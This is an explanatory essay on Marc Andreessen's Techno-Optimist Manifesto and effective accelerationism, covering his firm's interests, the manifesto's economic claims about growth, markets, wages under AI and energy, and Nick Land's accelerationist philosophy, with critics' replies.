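# The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and effective accelerationism

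## The manifesto, its author and its setting

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is an essay that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published on 16 October 2023 on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz. He argues that technology, driven by free markets, is the source of nearly everything good in human life, and that the ideas holding it back do grave harm. Techno-optimism is a broader and older view that technological progress is the main cause of human welfare and will keep improving it. Andreessen's version adds that markets should direct this progress and that very little should restrain it.

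Commentators often call the essay a manifesto for effective accelerationism ("e/acc"), a movement that began among pseudonymous Twitter accounts in 2022 and urges the fastest possible development of technology, especially artificial intelligence. The label is partly accurate, since Andreessen declares his support for accelerationism and honours two of the movement's accounts, but the movement predates the essay, and he never names it there.

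### Andreessen and his firm

Andreessen was born in Iowa in 1971, grew up in Wisconsin and studied computer science at the University of Illinois. There he and Eric Bina wrote Mosaic, a web browser released in 1993. Unlike earlier browsers, Mosaic showed pictures in line with the text instead of in a separate window, and it did much to bring the web to the general public. In 1994 he and Jim Clark founded Netscape, whose browser held more than 90 percent of the market in the mid-1990s and then lost nearly all of it, mostly to Microsoft's Internet Explorer. He then co-founded the software company Loudcloud, later renamed Opsware, which Hewlett-Packard bought.

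He has been a general partner of Andreessen Horowitz since July 2009, according to the biography in Meta's *Leadership and governance*. He co-founded the firm with Ben Horowitz, and it is known as "a16z", after the sixteen letters between the first and last of its name. He had joined the board of Facebook, now Meta, a year earlier and is still a member. He is also a director of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The manifesto's author is therefore an engineer who played a real part in the history of the web and a director of one of the world's largest social media companies, which is also a major developer of AI.

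A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and buys stakes in young private companies. Most of these companies return little. The firm earns a yearly fee plus a share of the profits, by convention about a fifth, so it depends on the few companies that grow enormous. A fund usually has around ten years to invest and pay out, so the firm gains when new technologies arrive quickly and find large markets early, and loses when a licensing rule or a moratorium delays a product for years, even if the product eventually sells well.

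a16z has much more money at stake than it did in 2023. In January 2026 it raised more than $15 billion, including $6.75 billion for its growth fund and $1.7 billion each for apps and infrastructure, according to *Andreessen Horowitz Raises More Than $15 Billion in New Funds* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that handled the fundraising. TechCrunch's *The Venture Firm That Ate Silicon Valley Just Raised Another $15 Billion* reports that this brought the firm's assets above $90 billion, and that Horowitz put the total raised at over 18 percent of all venture money allocated in the United States in 2025. In August the firm raised another $1.1 billion for chips, data centres and robotics (Stanciuc, 2026, *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI*).

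The firm also has a stake in what governments decide. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a hostile survey of its portfolio for the watchdog group The Midas Project, reports that a16z helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a political fund that may spend without limit on elections. In June 2026 Andreessen joined the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's civilian leadership. *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that his firm has billions invested in military technology.

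The sums were not yet this large when Andreessen wrote the manifesto, but his financial interest already lay in the same direction. That is a reason to check his claims carefully, but not to think them false. He may well have held these beliefs first and been drawn to venture capital because of them.

### The argument over AI in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks millions of people were using it. Rival companies hurried to release their own chatbots. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, signed it. The laboratories did not stop, but in May the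 heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

This is a fear of existential risk, the technical term for a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. A large asteroid strike is one example. The worry about AI is that people will build systems more capable than themselves, that these systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that by then nobody will be able to correct them.

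Many of the people who took this worry seriously early on came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good possible. It took shape around Oxford in about 2010 and at first focused largely on global poverty and health; later many of its members and donors turned to AI. Its reputation suffered badly in late 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange of its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed and police arrested him. The name "effective accelerationism" is a play on "effective altruism", and the founders of e/acc meant it as a rebuke.

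Andreessen had already argued in favour of AI in "Why AI Will Save the World", published in June 2023, four months before the manifesto. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) introduced the manifesto as a follow-up to that piece. Two weeks after the manifesto appeared, President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, and in the same week Britain hosted the first international summit on the subject.

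On 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Vitalik Buterin (2023), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, saw a debate similar to the manifesto's in that dispute. He noted in *My techno-optimism* that much of the discussion concerned the dangers of superintelligent AI and the possibility that OpenAI was moving too fast. This is a fair description of the discussion but a weaker explanation of the dismissal, since the board's stated complaint was that Altman had not been candid with it.

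Andreessen never mentions the pause letter, ChatGPT or effective altruism in the manifesto, which makes it hard to read as a reply to the letter. The phrase "existential risk" occurs once, in a list of slogans he considers hostile. AI takes up most of one of the fifteen parts, and nuclear power gets similar attention in the next. But many prominent people were proposing to slow AI down in October 2023, which explains the strong language of one passage, where Andreessen writes that slowing AI down will cost lives and calls the resulting preventable deaths "a form of murder".

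### What the document contains

The essay has about 5,200 words under fifteen headings, according to *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (Jones, 2023), a report published the day it came out. Andreessen argues, roughly, that everything good depends on economic growth. Growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology, and only technology can sustain it, because population is levelling off and natural resources are limited. Free markets develop technology best, because the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among buyers and sellers, and no central planner can gather it. Technology and markets feed each other in an upward spiral, which people should deliberately speed up. Its main inputs are intelligence and energy, so AI and nuclear power deserve special effort. Falling prices lead to material abundance and then to a much larger population,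 which will have more ideas and start the cycle again. He concludes that anyone who slows this down deprives people of enormous benefits, and that much of what passes for caution or responsibility is really a campaign against human flourishing.

The manifesto's moral conclusion depends on its economic claims. If growth does not bring all the benefits Andreessen attributes to it, or if some technologies destroy more than they create, his charge against people who urge caution is much weaker.

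The order of the sections follows the argument only loosely. "Lies" lists accusations against technology, such as that it takes jobs, widens inequality and ruins the environment, in sentences that begin "We are told". In "Truth", Andreessen replies like a preacher, saying "I am here to bring the good news." Most of the economics is in "Technology" and "Markets", and "The Techno-Capital Machine" joins the two under a phrase Andreessen credits to the British philosopher Nick Land. "Intelligence" and "Energy" cover the inputs. In "Abundance", he looks forward to physical goods as cheap as pencils and a world of 50 billion people or more, and in "Not Utopia, But Close Enough", he denies that any of this is utopian.

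The manifesto then moves from economics to character. "Becoming Technological Supermen" and "Technological Values" praise adventure, ambition, aggression and strength, partly in words adapted from an Italian manifesto of 1909. "The Meaning of Life" describes techno-optimism as "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". In "The Enemy", Andreessen alleges a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology and lists twelve of the names he says it has gone under, including "sustainability" and "tech ethics". He follows these with thirteen sentences that begin "Our enemy is", but insists that the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. "The Future" ends with "It's time to build", which is almost the title of an essay he wrote in April 2020. The manifesto closes with a list of 56 "patron saints", which he offers "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations".

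Jones counted the phrase "We believe" 113 times, or about once every 46 words. The political scientist Henry Farrell arrived at the same figure that December, in an article for *The Economist* that compared the essay to a creed. The repetition makes the argument harder to test because it puts very different kinds of statement into the same form. Andreessen uses it for an economic proposition that people can check against evidence (markets set wages according to what a worker adds to output), a moral judgment (advancing technology is among the most virtuous things a person can do) and a hope (humanity's descendants "will live in the stars"). When he does lean on an authority, as with the economist William Nordhaus on how little of an invention's value goes to its inventor, he gives the name but doesn't cite the work.

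Jones noticed that the manifesto mentions regulation only once, when Andreessen puts "regulatory capture" on his list of enemies. This is surprising in an essay so widely read as an attack on regulation. Regulatory capture is the economists' term for an industry getting control of the agency that is supposed to police it, and many people who favour strict regulation oppose it too. Readers have to infer Andreessen's hostility to rules from what he writes about central planning, bureaucracy and precaution.

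### Accelerationism without e/acc

The word "accelerationism" occurs once in the manifesto. Andreessen says he believes in it and defines it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He says its purpose is to keep the spiral of technology and capital rising forever. The terms "effective accelerationism" and "e/acc" do not occur in the text. "e/acc" does appear near the top of the page in the copy posted the same day on Andreessen's Substack newsletter, but only in a reader's comment displayed above the essay.

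The link to the movement in the text itself is the list of patron saints, which includes @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, two of the accounts that launched e/acc. They come first and second only because the list is alphabetical by first name or handle, and the "@" sign sorts ahead of the letters. The list also includes Ada Lovelace, Andy Warhol and Bertrand Russell, so an entry on it hardly proves that Andreessen accepts everything that person believes. It does show that he had read the e/acc accounts, admired them and wanted his readers to follow them. Any stronger conclusion has to rest on what he has said elsewhere.

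### Whose manifesto?

Andreessen is the only author named on the manifesto's page. According to a disclaimer at the foot, posts on the site express the views of the individuals concerned and "are not the views of" a16z's management company or its affiliates. Some early notices nevertheless credited the essay to the firm, as Silicon Florist's *a16z releases "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"* (2023) did in its headline, and "a16z's manifesto" is still a common shorthand.

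The disclaimer deserves only modest weight because it is standard legal text. The same wording appears under *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast episode about the essay that the firm's two founders released five days later. However, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), a political statement on behalf of start-ups, lists a16z itself as a third author, and the manifesto has no such byline. The manifesto's constant "we" also plainly means techno-optimists at large, including those Andreessen hopes to recruit, rather than the partners of a venture firm, since he writes that some of "us" are left wing and some right wing.

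The essay is Andreessen's own, but the other founder of his firm, a16z, helped to promote it, and the firm has kept it in circulation. On 1 January 2026 a16z reissued the podcast episode with a link to the full text and a note that calls the manifesto "Marc Andreessen's essay".

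## The economic argument: growth, markets and abundance

Set out in order, the economic claims that Andreessen makes in the manifesto are these:

1. Everything good depends on economic growth.
2. Only technology can keep growth going forever.
3. Free markets direct technology better than any other arrangement.
4. In a free market the gains from technology flow to everyone, through cheaper goods, plentiful jobs and higher wages.
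5. More technology under freer markets will therefore bring material abundance for all.

Most economists would accept softer versions of Andreessen's claims about growth, technology and markets. His claim that the gains reach everyone is much harder to defend, and his promise of abundance for all depends on it.

### Does everything good come from growth?

For most of history nearly everyone was poor, and about half of all children died before adulthood. Over the past two centuries average incomes have risen more than tenfold and life expectancy has more than doubled. In *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, Pethokoukis (2023) complains that reviewers who dismissed the manifesto as libertarian fantasy were attacking ideas taught in introductory economics. He quotes Gregory Mankiw's popular textbook, which ranks long-run growth as the most important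 determinant of a nation's economic well-being.

Mankiw's sentence is about economic well-being, though, while Andreessen writes about "everything good". Costa Ricans live a little longer than Americans on about a third of the income. The economics blogger Noah Smith endorses the manifesto in *Thoughts on techno-optimism* but describes a way for growth to go wrong. In his example, a small band of people lives off a grove of fruit trees. They invent a way to cook the seeds, so they eat better and their measured output rises. Because they eat the seeds, no new trees grow, and eventually they go hungry.

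A defender can answer that Costa Ricans owe much of their long lives to vaccines and antibiotics developed in richer countries. Smith's own remedy for the grove is another invention, a way to cultivate seedlings. Both points support the view that growth does a great deal of good, but they don't fully defend Andreessen, who never considers that a society might sensibly give up a little growth for cleaner air or safer cars.

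### Why technology, and why growth has slowed

The argument for technology starts from diminishing returns. A second oven helps a baker a lot, and a tenth hardly at all. Economists write this as a simple sum:

growth of output per hour = growth of A + α × growth of capital per hour

Here α is about one third, and A stands for everything that lets people produce more from the same equipment and hours. If A stays fixed and firms add 3 percent more equipment per hour of work each year, output per hour grows by only 1 percent a year. The equipment therefore takes an ever larger share of output, until the country can no longer keep adding it at that rate. Only growth in A can continue indefinitely. Robert Solow, who devised this method, estimated in 1957 that A accounted for about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949.

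Andreessen's claim here is well supported, but A, the productivity term in growth models, covers much more than the technology venture capitalists can invest in. It also includes better management, sounder law and anything else economists failed to measure.

American output per hour has also been growing more slowly. It rose by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by an average of 1.6 percent a year since, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025) from ITIF, a think tank that favours innovation. At the later rate, output per hour takes about 44 years to double, up from about 30. The slow period includes the spread of smartphones, cloud computing and social media, and all the years a16z has existed. The productivity record since 2007 fits poorly with Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", cited by Andreessen, which holds that technological advances feed on themselves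 and come faster and faster.

One explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Smith finds this kind of evidence fairly plausible but replies that richer societies can afford to pay more for each discovery.

AI could give Andreessen a better reply, because a shortage of researchers matters less if machines can do much of the research. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) says that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development.

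### What markets do well, and what they leave out

The manifesto's case for markets comes from Friedrich Hayek. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know about the mine. No ministry could gather the facts quickly enough to tell them all to do the same. The history of planned economies supports Hayek's argument.

But showing that officials should not set the price of tin does not show that buyers and sellers by themselves direct technology best. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2023) quoted the manifesto's phrase "willing buyer meets willing seller" and objected that the internet and the web did not develop that way, as Andreessen "ought to remember". An American defence research agency paid for the network that grew into the internet. Tim Berners-Lee invented the web at CERN, a physics laboratory that European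 governments fund, and CERN gave it away. Andreessen and Bina wrote Mosaic at a university supercomputing centre with federal science funding.

Smith explains that most of the benefit of a discovery goes to people who paid nothing towards it, such as copycats and later inventors. Economists call this a positive externality. Private firms do too little research as a result, because they compare the cost with only their own share of the benefit. Governments try to make up the difference with patents, grants and tax credits, but Smith thinks they still do far too little. If innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, as Andreessen claims, the problem looks enormous. Andreessen calls this "inherently philanthropic", and Smith answers that nobody expects philanthropy to meet most social needs.

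Dave Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, is far more hostile. In *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new*, he traces Silicon Valley to public spending during the space race, venture capital to changes in 1970s tax policy, and Tesla to California's emissions trading. He also objects to treating technology as a dial that people can only turn up or down. How AI develops will depend on whether the biggest profits lie in weapons or laboratory science, and on whether agencies must audit a system for bias before they use it. Karpf would also accelerate technology, but by taxing billionaires more and quintupling the budget of the National Science Foundation.

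Andreessen also asserts that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels", though his own experience gives him reason to doubt it. Netscape, which he co-founded, was the best-known company harmed by the conduct over which the American government sued Microsoft, and in 2001 an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected a monopoly. Smith points to a benefit of weak competition. The transistor came out of Bell Labs and much of the groundwork for generative AI out of Google, and both companies could afford such research because they faced so little competition.

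The best defence is that Andreessen opposes central planning, not public science. He lists basic research among the things that market wealth pays for, and Pethokoukis says that government has a big role in research that business tends to avoid. If the claim is only that governments should fund early research and markets should turn the results into cheap products, most of these critics would agree. But that claim does not show that freer markets are the main thing technology needs.

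The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimism* that a society in which everyone shared Andreessen's optimism might invent less, because engineers improve technology by concentrating on what is wrong with it. The internet existed for decades before the public had much use for it, and Andreessen helped build a browser because the existing tools were clunky. Gans wrongly says that Andreessen asks readers to tag themselves "effective accelerationists", a phrase that is not in the manifesto. The error doesn't affect Gans's main argument, but Andreessen could fairly reply that wanting to fix a product is itself optimistic.

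### Nordhaus and the two percent

Andreessen supports the claim that everyone gains with one statistic. He says William Nordhaus has shown that innovators capture about 2 percent of the value of their technology and the other 98 percent "flows through to society", a ratio he gives as 50 to 1.

Andreessen's figure for the share of benefits that innovators keep comes from Nordhaus's 2004 paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, and he reports it correctly. The paper covers American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with changes in prices and profits across the economy, rather than following individual inventions. When productivity rises, profits should rise if innovators keep the gains, and prices should fall if competition passes them on. He estimated that innovators capture about 7 percent of the benefit at first and that this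 share shrinks by about a fifth each year as rivals catch up. After ten years they capture less than 1 percent, while the public goes on benefiting. Over an innovation's whole life, the innovator's share comes to 2.2 percent.

Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on investment, so the 2 percent excludes investors' ordinary earnings. His data also end before Facebook was founded and Google went public. Companies whose products become more useful as more people join may hold off imitators for longer, so the share could be higher today.

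A larger problem is that the figure is an average for a whole economy. If an invention creates $100 of value and the inventor keeps $2, the other $98 could go to millions of poor households or to a few thousand rich ones without changing the average. The figure also leaves out harm to people who neither made nor bought the product. Leaded petrol, for example, was cheap and useful to drivers, but it damaged the brains of children who lived near roads. Nordhaus would hardly dispute this, since he won his Nobel Prize for working out how to include the costs of climate change in economic models and has long argued for a carbon tax.

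An average also doesn't show that any particular product benefits its buyers. Karpf points to small investors who lost their savings in cryptocurrency ventures of the kind a16z had been promoting. Still, Nordhaus's work gives good reason to think that buyers as a group usually gain much more from new technology than its makers do. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites later studies that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access.

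### Comparative advantage and the forty-cent wage

Most people get their income from work, so what they can buy depends on wages as well as prices. Andreessen argues that technology raises wages because it raises productivity, and markets pay workers according to their marginal productivity. He says 300 years of history prove this.

The mistake is in the word "productivity", which can mean output per worker or a worker's marginal product, the extra output that one more hour of work brings. A new machine can raise a factory's output per worker while making that extra hour worth less. The historical record is good on the whole. According to Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974 after inflation. But wages lagged far behind output at the start of the industrial age. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated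 that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent.

Andreessen also argues that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". David Ricardo set out the idea in 1817: people gain by specialising in work that requires them to give up the least other work, even if someone else is better at everything. In Smith's example, a venture capitalist named Marc types faster than his secretary but still pays the secretary to type, because an hour of his time is worth more spent on deals.

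Suppose a cook makes 2 meals an hour and a machine makes 50, and anyone can hire as many machines as they like for $10 an hour. Competition pushes the price of a meal down to the cost of making it by machine, $10 ÷ 50 = $0.20. Nobody will pay the cook more than that for a meal, so she earns at most 2 × $0.20 = $0.40 an hour.

Comparative advantage still holds when a machine is better than a person at every task, but the person's wage can be very low. Suppose that in an hour a cook can make 2 meals or give 1 haircut, while a machine can make 50 meals or give 100 haircuts. The cook gives up 2 meals for every haircut and the machine gives up only half a meal, so her comparative advantage is in meals. If a meal sells for $0.20 and a haircut for $0.10, she earns $0.40 an hour by cooking. She is still better off specialising, because that buys 4 haircuts and she could give only 1 herself in the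 same time.

The cook can still buy 2 meals with an hour's pay, the same number she cooks in that hour. But she can afford less of anything the machines have not made cheaper. If cooks used to earn $20 an hour, a rent of $1,000 a month took 50 hours of work. It now takes 2,500 hours, which is more than the roughly 730 hours in a month.

The result changes if machine time is scarce. Suppose there are only a few machines and drug companies will pay $1,000 an hour for them. A restaurant must match that, so a machine-made meal costs $1,000 ÷ 50 = $20. If diners will pay $20 for a meal, the cook can earn up to $40 an hour. In general:

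highest possible wage = (human output per hour ÷ machine output per hour) × hire price of the machine

The wage depends on the hire price, which comparative advantage doesn't determine. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that the principle determines who should do which task but not what anyone is paid. Ricardo's theory doesn't guarantee employment either, because the standard model assumes that everyone who wants work has it.

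Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gave the most careful defence of Andreessen's side. He supposes that a unit of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. It still makes sense for the human to see the patient, because the computing power is worth more in engineering. But this holds only if AI is limited by a resource that people don't need, such as computing power, rather than one they do, such as energy or land. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but they needed stables and human care, and their owners found better uses for the space and time.

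When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had only said good wages were possible. He also recommended a legal limit on how much land and energy data centres may use, which makes his argument awkward for an accelerationist to rely on.

Smith's critics doubt that computing power will stay scarce enough. He answers that it would stay scarce however much was built, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for AI and bid up its price. This is true while builders can't add machines fast enough to meet demand. Once they can, competition brings the price of hiring a machine back down to what it costs to build and run, and the cook's pay falls back to forty cents. Smith's best evidence that they can't is that the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years. Steve Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, thinks Smith was misled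 by the beauty of the model, whose simplifying assumptions fail under strong AI.

In a formal model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Smith summarises, automation makes the tasks that only people can do more valuable, so wages can rise for a long time. When machines take over the last of those tasks, wages fall suddenly, though not to zero. If the model is right, we should expect a long rise in wages before such a fall, so 300 years of rising wages are weak evidence against one.

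Andreessen's own programme makes the problem worse, because he wants intelligence and energy to become "too cheap to meter". That means pushing the price of hiring the machine in the cook's kitchen towards zero, and her maximum wage falls with it.

Andreessen also cites Milton Friedman's remark that human wants are infinite, and concludes that job growth can continue forever. Wants may well be endless, but someone who wants a meal doesn't necessarily want a human to cook it. The argument is stronger for services in which a person is part of the product, such as live sport and companionship. Nobody knows whether there would be enough of those jobs for everyone who wants one.

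### AI, wages and productivity in 2025 and 2026

The AI boom has begun to provide evidence about growth. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how building data centres had affected the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. He estimated that this had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because Americans import most of the equipment. When the accompanying stock market boom is included, the estimated gain in GDP is about 0.6 percent, and unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower.

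These figures measure the effect of spending money on AI, and they would look much the same if the data centres turned out to be useless. Andreessen's argument is about productivity. Furman calls the signs of an effect on productivity "debatable and not large", and he left that effect out of the simulation.

Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), reports a rough estimate that Furman gave in July. American productivity growth had averaged 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, and AI had perhaps added half a percentage point in total. Furman thought that about a tenth of firms had learned to use AI well. He expects future productivity growth of about 2.5 percent a year instead of 1.5, not the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. In the same article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD denies that there has been an AI miracle. By his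 calculation, the gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from getting more out of the same workers and equipment, and the contribution from this source had turned negative in 2026.

The Federal Reserve staff paper is closer to Furman's view. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on jobs, and they think the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI. They see some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. But they expect large, lasting productivity effects and think most of the job market's transition is still to come.

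Optimists say the payoff has already started. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported in February that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, in which firms first lose output while they reorganise around a new technology and gain only later. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, so small effects less than four years after ChatGPT do little to weaken Andreessen's case. The early trouble for young workers deserves more attention, because he says technology drives wages "up, not down" and makes no exception for beginners.

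Averages also conceal differences in ownership. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release. Smith worries that most people might get a small raise while a few owners of AI become richer than anyone in history. Replying to Smith's defence of the manifesto, Karpf argues that technology's benefits spread widely only when government policies spread them, and that Andreessen's politics would protect investors from those policies. Andreessen does write that profits are compatible with a welfare system "that protects the vulnerable". Gans accepts that this may be true in principle but says that history has been different.

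### Falling prices

Andreessen proposes falling prices as the test of abundance. He approvingly quotes Andy Warhol's observation that the President and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke.

The price of computing has collapsed, but housing, medical care and university have become more expensive in many rich countries. Karpf says the grimmest part of reading old issues of the technology magazine *Wired* is the occasional mention of what a home used to cost. Economists' standard explanation for some of this is Baumol's cost disease. A nurse can't care for many more patients an hour than in 1960, but hospitals must pay nurses enough to keep them from leaving for industries where productivity has risen, so nursing becomes more expensive. Andreessen argued in March 2023 that regulation keeps these prices high. Regulation explains a good part of the price of housing, because planning rules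 stop people from building, though technology also can't create more land in the middle of San Francisco. It explains much less of the price of nursing.

AI has so far raised some prices. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Federal Reserve's blog, reports that the major AI companies committed about $300 billion to investment in 2025, and that the resulting demand has made memory chips and now consumer electronics more expensive. Carollo and colleagues judge these effects large enough to raise overall inflation. Shortages like this usually end when manufacturers build more factories. Meanwhile, the cost of work done by AI has been falling quickly, and the same paper cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient every year.

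### Energy, carbon and fifty billion people

Andreessen wants to raise everyone to the level of energy use "we have" and then multiply everyone's use by 1,000, the most extravagant number in the manifesto.

By a rough calculation, this would warm the Earth by more than 30 degrees Celsius on average, even with no carbon emissions. An average American uses energy at a rate of between 9 and 10 kilowatts, counting every fuel. If all eight billion people did the same, they would use about 75 terawatts, nearly four times what the world uses now. Multiplying that by 1,000 gives 75,000 terawatts, compared with the roughly 120,000 terawatts the Earth absorbs from the sun. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it comes from coal or fusion, so the planet would have to shed about 60 percent more heat than it does today, and it would get hotter until it did.

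Perhaps Andreessen didn't mean the number literally, or expects most of the energy to be used in space. The first step of his plan, bringing everyone up to the American level of energy use with clean power, would be hugely expensive but physically possible, and it would transform life in poor countries.

He also claims that Americans emit less carbon per person than they did 100 years ago, "even without nuclear power". Long-run estimates, such as the Global Carbon Project's, put American emissions at around 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person in the early 1920s, when coal heated homes and drove the railways. They climbed above 20 tonnes by the early 1970s and had fallen back to about 15 by 2022. The claim is roughly right, though the two figures are so close that the answer can depend on the years compared. But the effect on the climate depends on total emissions, which have roughly tripled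 since 1923, as has the American population. The words about nuclear power are wrong, because the United States has the largest fleet of reactors in the world, and they generate nearly a fifth of its electricity.

Andreessen is right that the Soviet Union treated its environment appallingly. He takes this as evidence that technologically advanced societies improve nature and stagnant ones ruin it. Smith, who shares his hopes for technology, credits environmental regulation with cleaning up air and water, and sees sustainability as an aim of innovation rather than an enemy of it.

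The last step in the argument concerns population. Andreessen follows the economist Julian Simon in believing that more people will have more ideas, and he thinks the Earth could "quite easily" hold 50 billion. He also writes that the world's population "may already be shrinking", but it was growing by about 70 million a year at the time, and the United Nations expects it to peak at a little over 10 billion in the 2080s.

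Modern growth theory supports Simon's point about ideas, since one person's discovery can benefit everybody. The argument is weaker in assuming that abundance leads people to have more children. Birth rates have fallen in almost every country that has grown rich, and Andreessen himself says that developed societies are "depopulating all over the world". Smith concludes that people with more choices have chosen smaller families, and he is content to let them. Unless that changes, richer societies will have fewer people to think of new things, and the spiral Andreessen describes will depend on ideas from AI.

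## Nick Land's accelerationism and Andreessen's version of it

Andreessen calls the upward spiral of technology and capital "the techno-capital machine" and credits the phrase to Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick until 1998. Land also wrote about such a spiral, but he expects it to dispose of humanity, while Andreessen promises that it will bring abundance to everyone.

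Land sketched the idea in "Machinic Desire" (1993) and in "Meltdown", a 1994 conference talk. Both are in his collected writings, *Fanged Noumena* (2011). They are hard to read because he mixes French philosophy with cyberpunk novels, *Blade Runner* and a lot of his own jargon. His *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) is much plainer.

### How Land's loop works

Land starts from the difference between two kinds of feedback. A thermostat works by negative feedback. When the room gets too warm, it switches the heating off and the temperature falls. Positive feedback pushes a system further in the direction it is already going. If a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, each pass through the amplifier makes the sound louder, until it becomes a howl.

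Modern history, for Land, is a positive feedback loop between commerce and industry. In plain terms, his argument across the three texts runs like this:

1. Profits buy machines. The machines make cheaper goods, the goods reach more customers, and the customers bring in more profit.
2. Owners can't step off. They stay rich only by going after the highest return, so the search for profit governs them as well as their workers.
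3. Wages are a cost, so firms keep replacing people with machines.
4. Thinking is a cost too. Markets eventually pay for machines that think, and from then on the loop can improve itself.
5. States, families and traditions hold the loop back, as a thermostat holds back a boiler. Land calls them the "human security system". They need time to reach decisions, and events leave them less and less of it, so in the end they fail.

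The first three steps are close to Marx, and most economists would recognise them but add that displaced workers have usually found other jobs. Land adds that the loop continues after it no longer needs people. He writes that it "grows in order to grow" and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future" is the best-known line of "Meltdown".

Land makes no exception for the rich. In "Machinic Desire", he asks what could be more impersonal than a wealthy capitalist trying to double $10 billion. He calls such a person a "servo-mechanism", an engineering term for a device that keeps correcting itself towards a set target, and adds that even these people are disappearing into automated finance.

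In the strangest part of his theory, Land describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. He seems to mean this fairly literally. His term "hyperstition" offers a more sober version, which Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, a 2025 profile, explains as a fiction that makes itself real. For example, investors who believe a forecast that AI will transform the economy put money into AI, which helps make the forecast true. All five steps of the theory work with causes coming before their effects, so readers who can't accept the time travel lose little by dropping it.

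"Meltdown" also contains a timetable. Land lists the years 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011 as thresholds in the process. The gaps between them are 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, so each is half the one before. If the halving continues, infinitely many thresholds fit into a finite time:

256 + 128 + 64 + … = 512 years, which ends in 2012

The editors' introduction to *Fanged Noumena* gives the same year, 2012, but nothing of the kind happened then. According to Compact, Land also told *The Guardian* in 1995 to expect a "really big upheaval" the following year. He was poor at predicting dates but better at predicting the technology. In "Meltdown" he preferred neural networks, which learn from examples, to the rule-based AI that many researchers then favoured, and today's AI companies build neural networks.

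### Where the word came from

The idea of accelerationism is older than its name, and it began on the left as an argument for getting beyond capitalism by letting it run. In an 1848 speech, Marx supported free trade because he thought it would hasten the revolution. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push further into it, and proposed to "accelerate the process". Land kept the idea of acceleration but dropped the aim of getting beyond capitalism. In his view, capitalism grows by constantly destroying itself.

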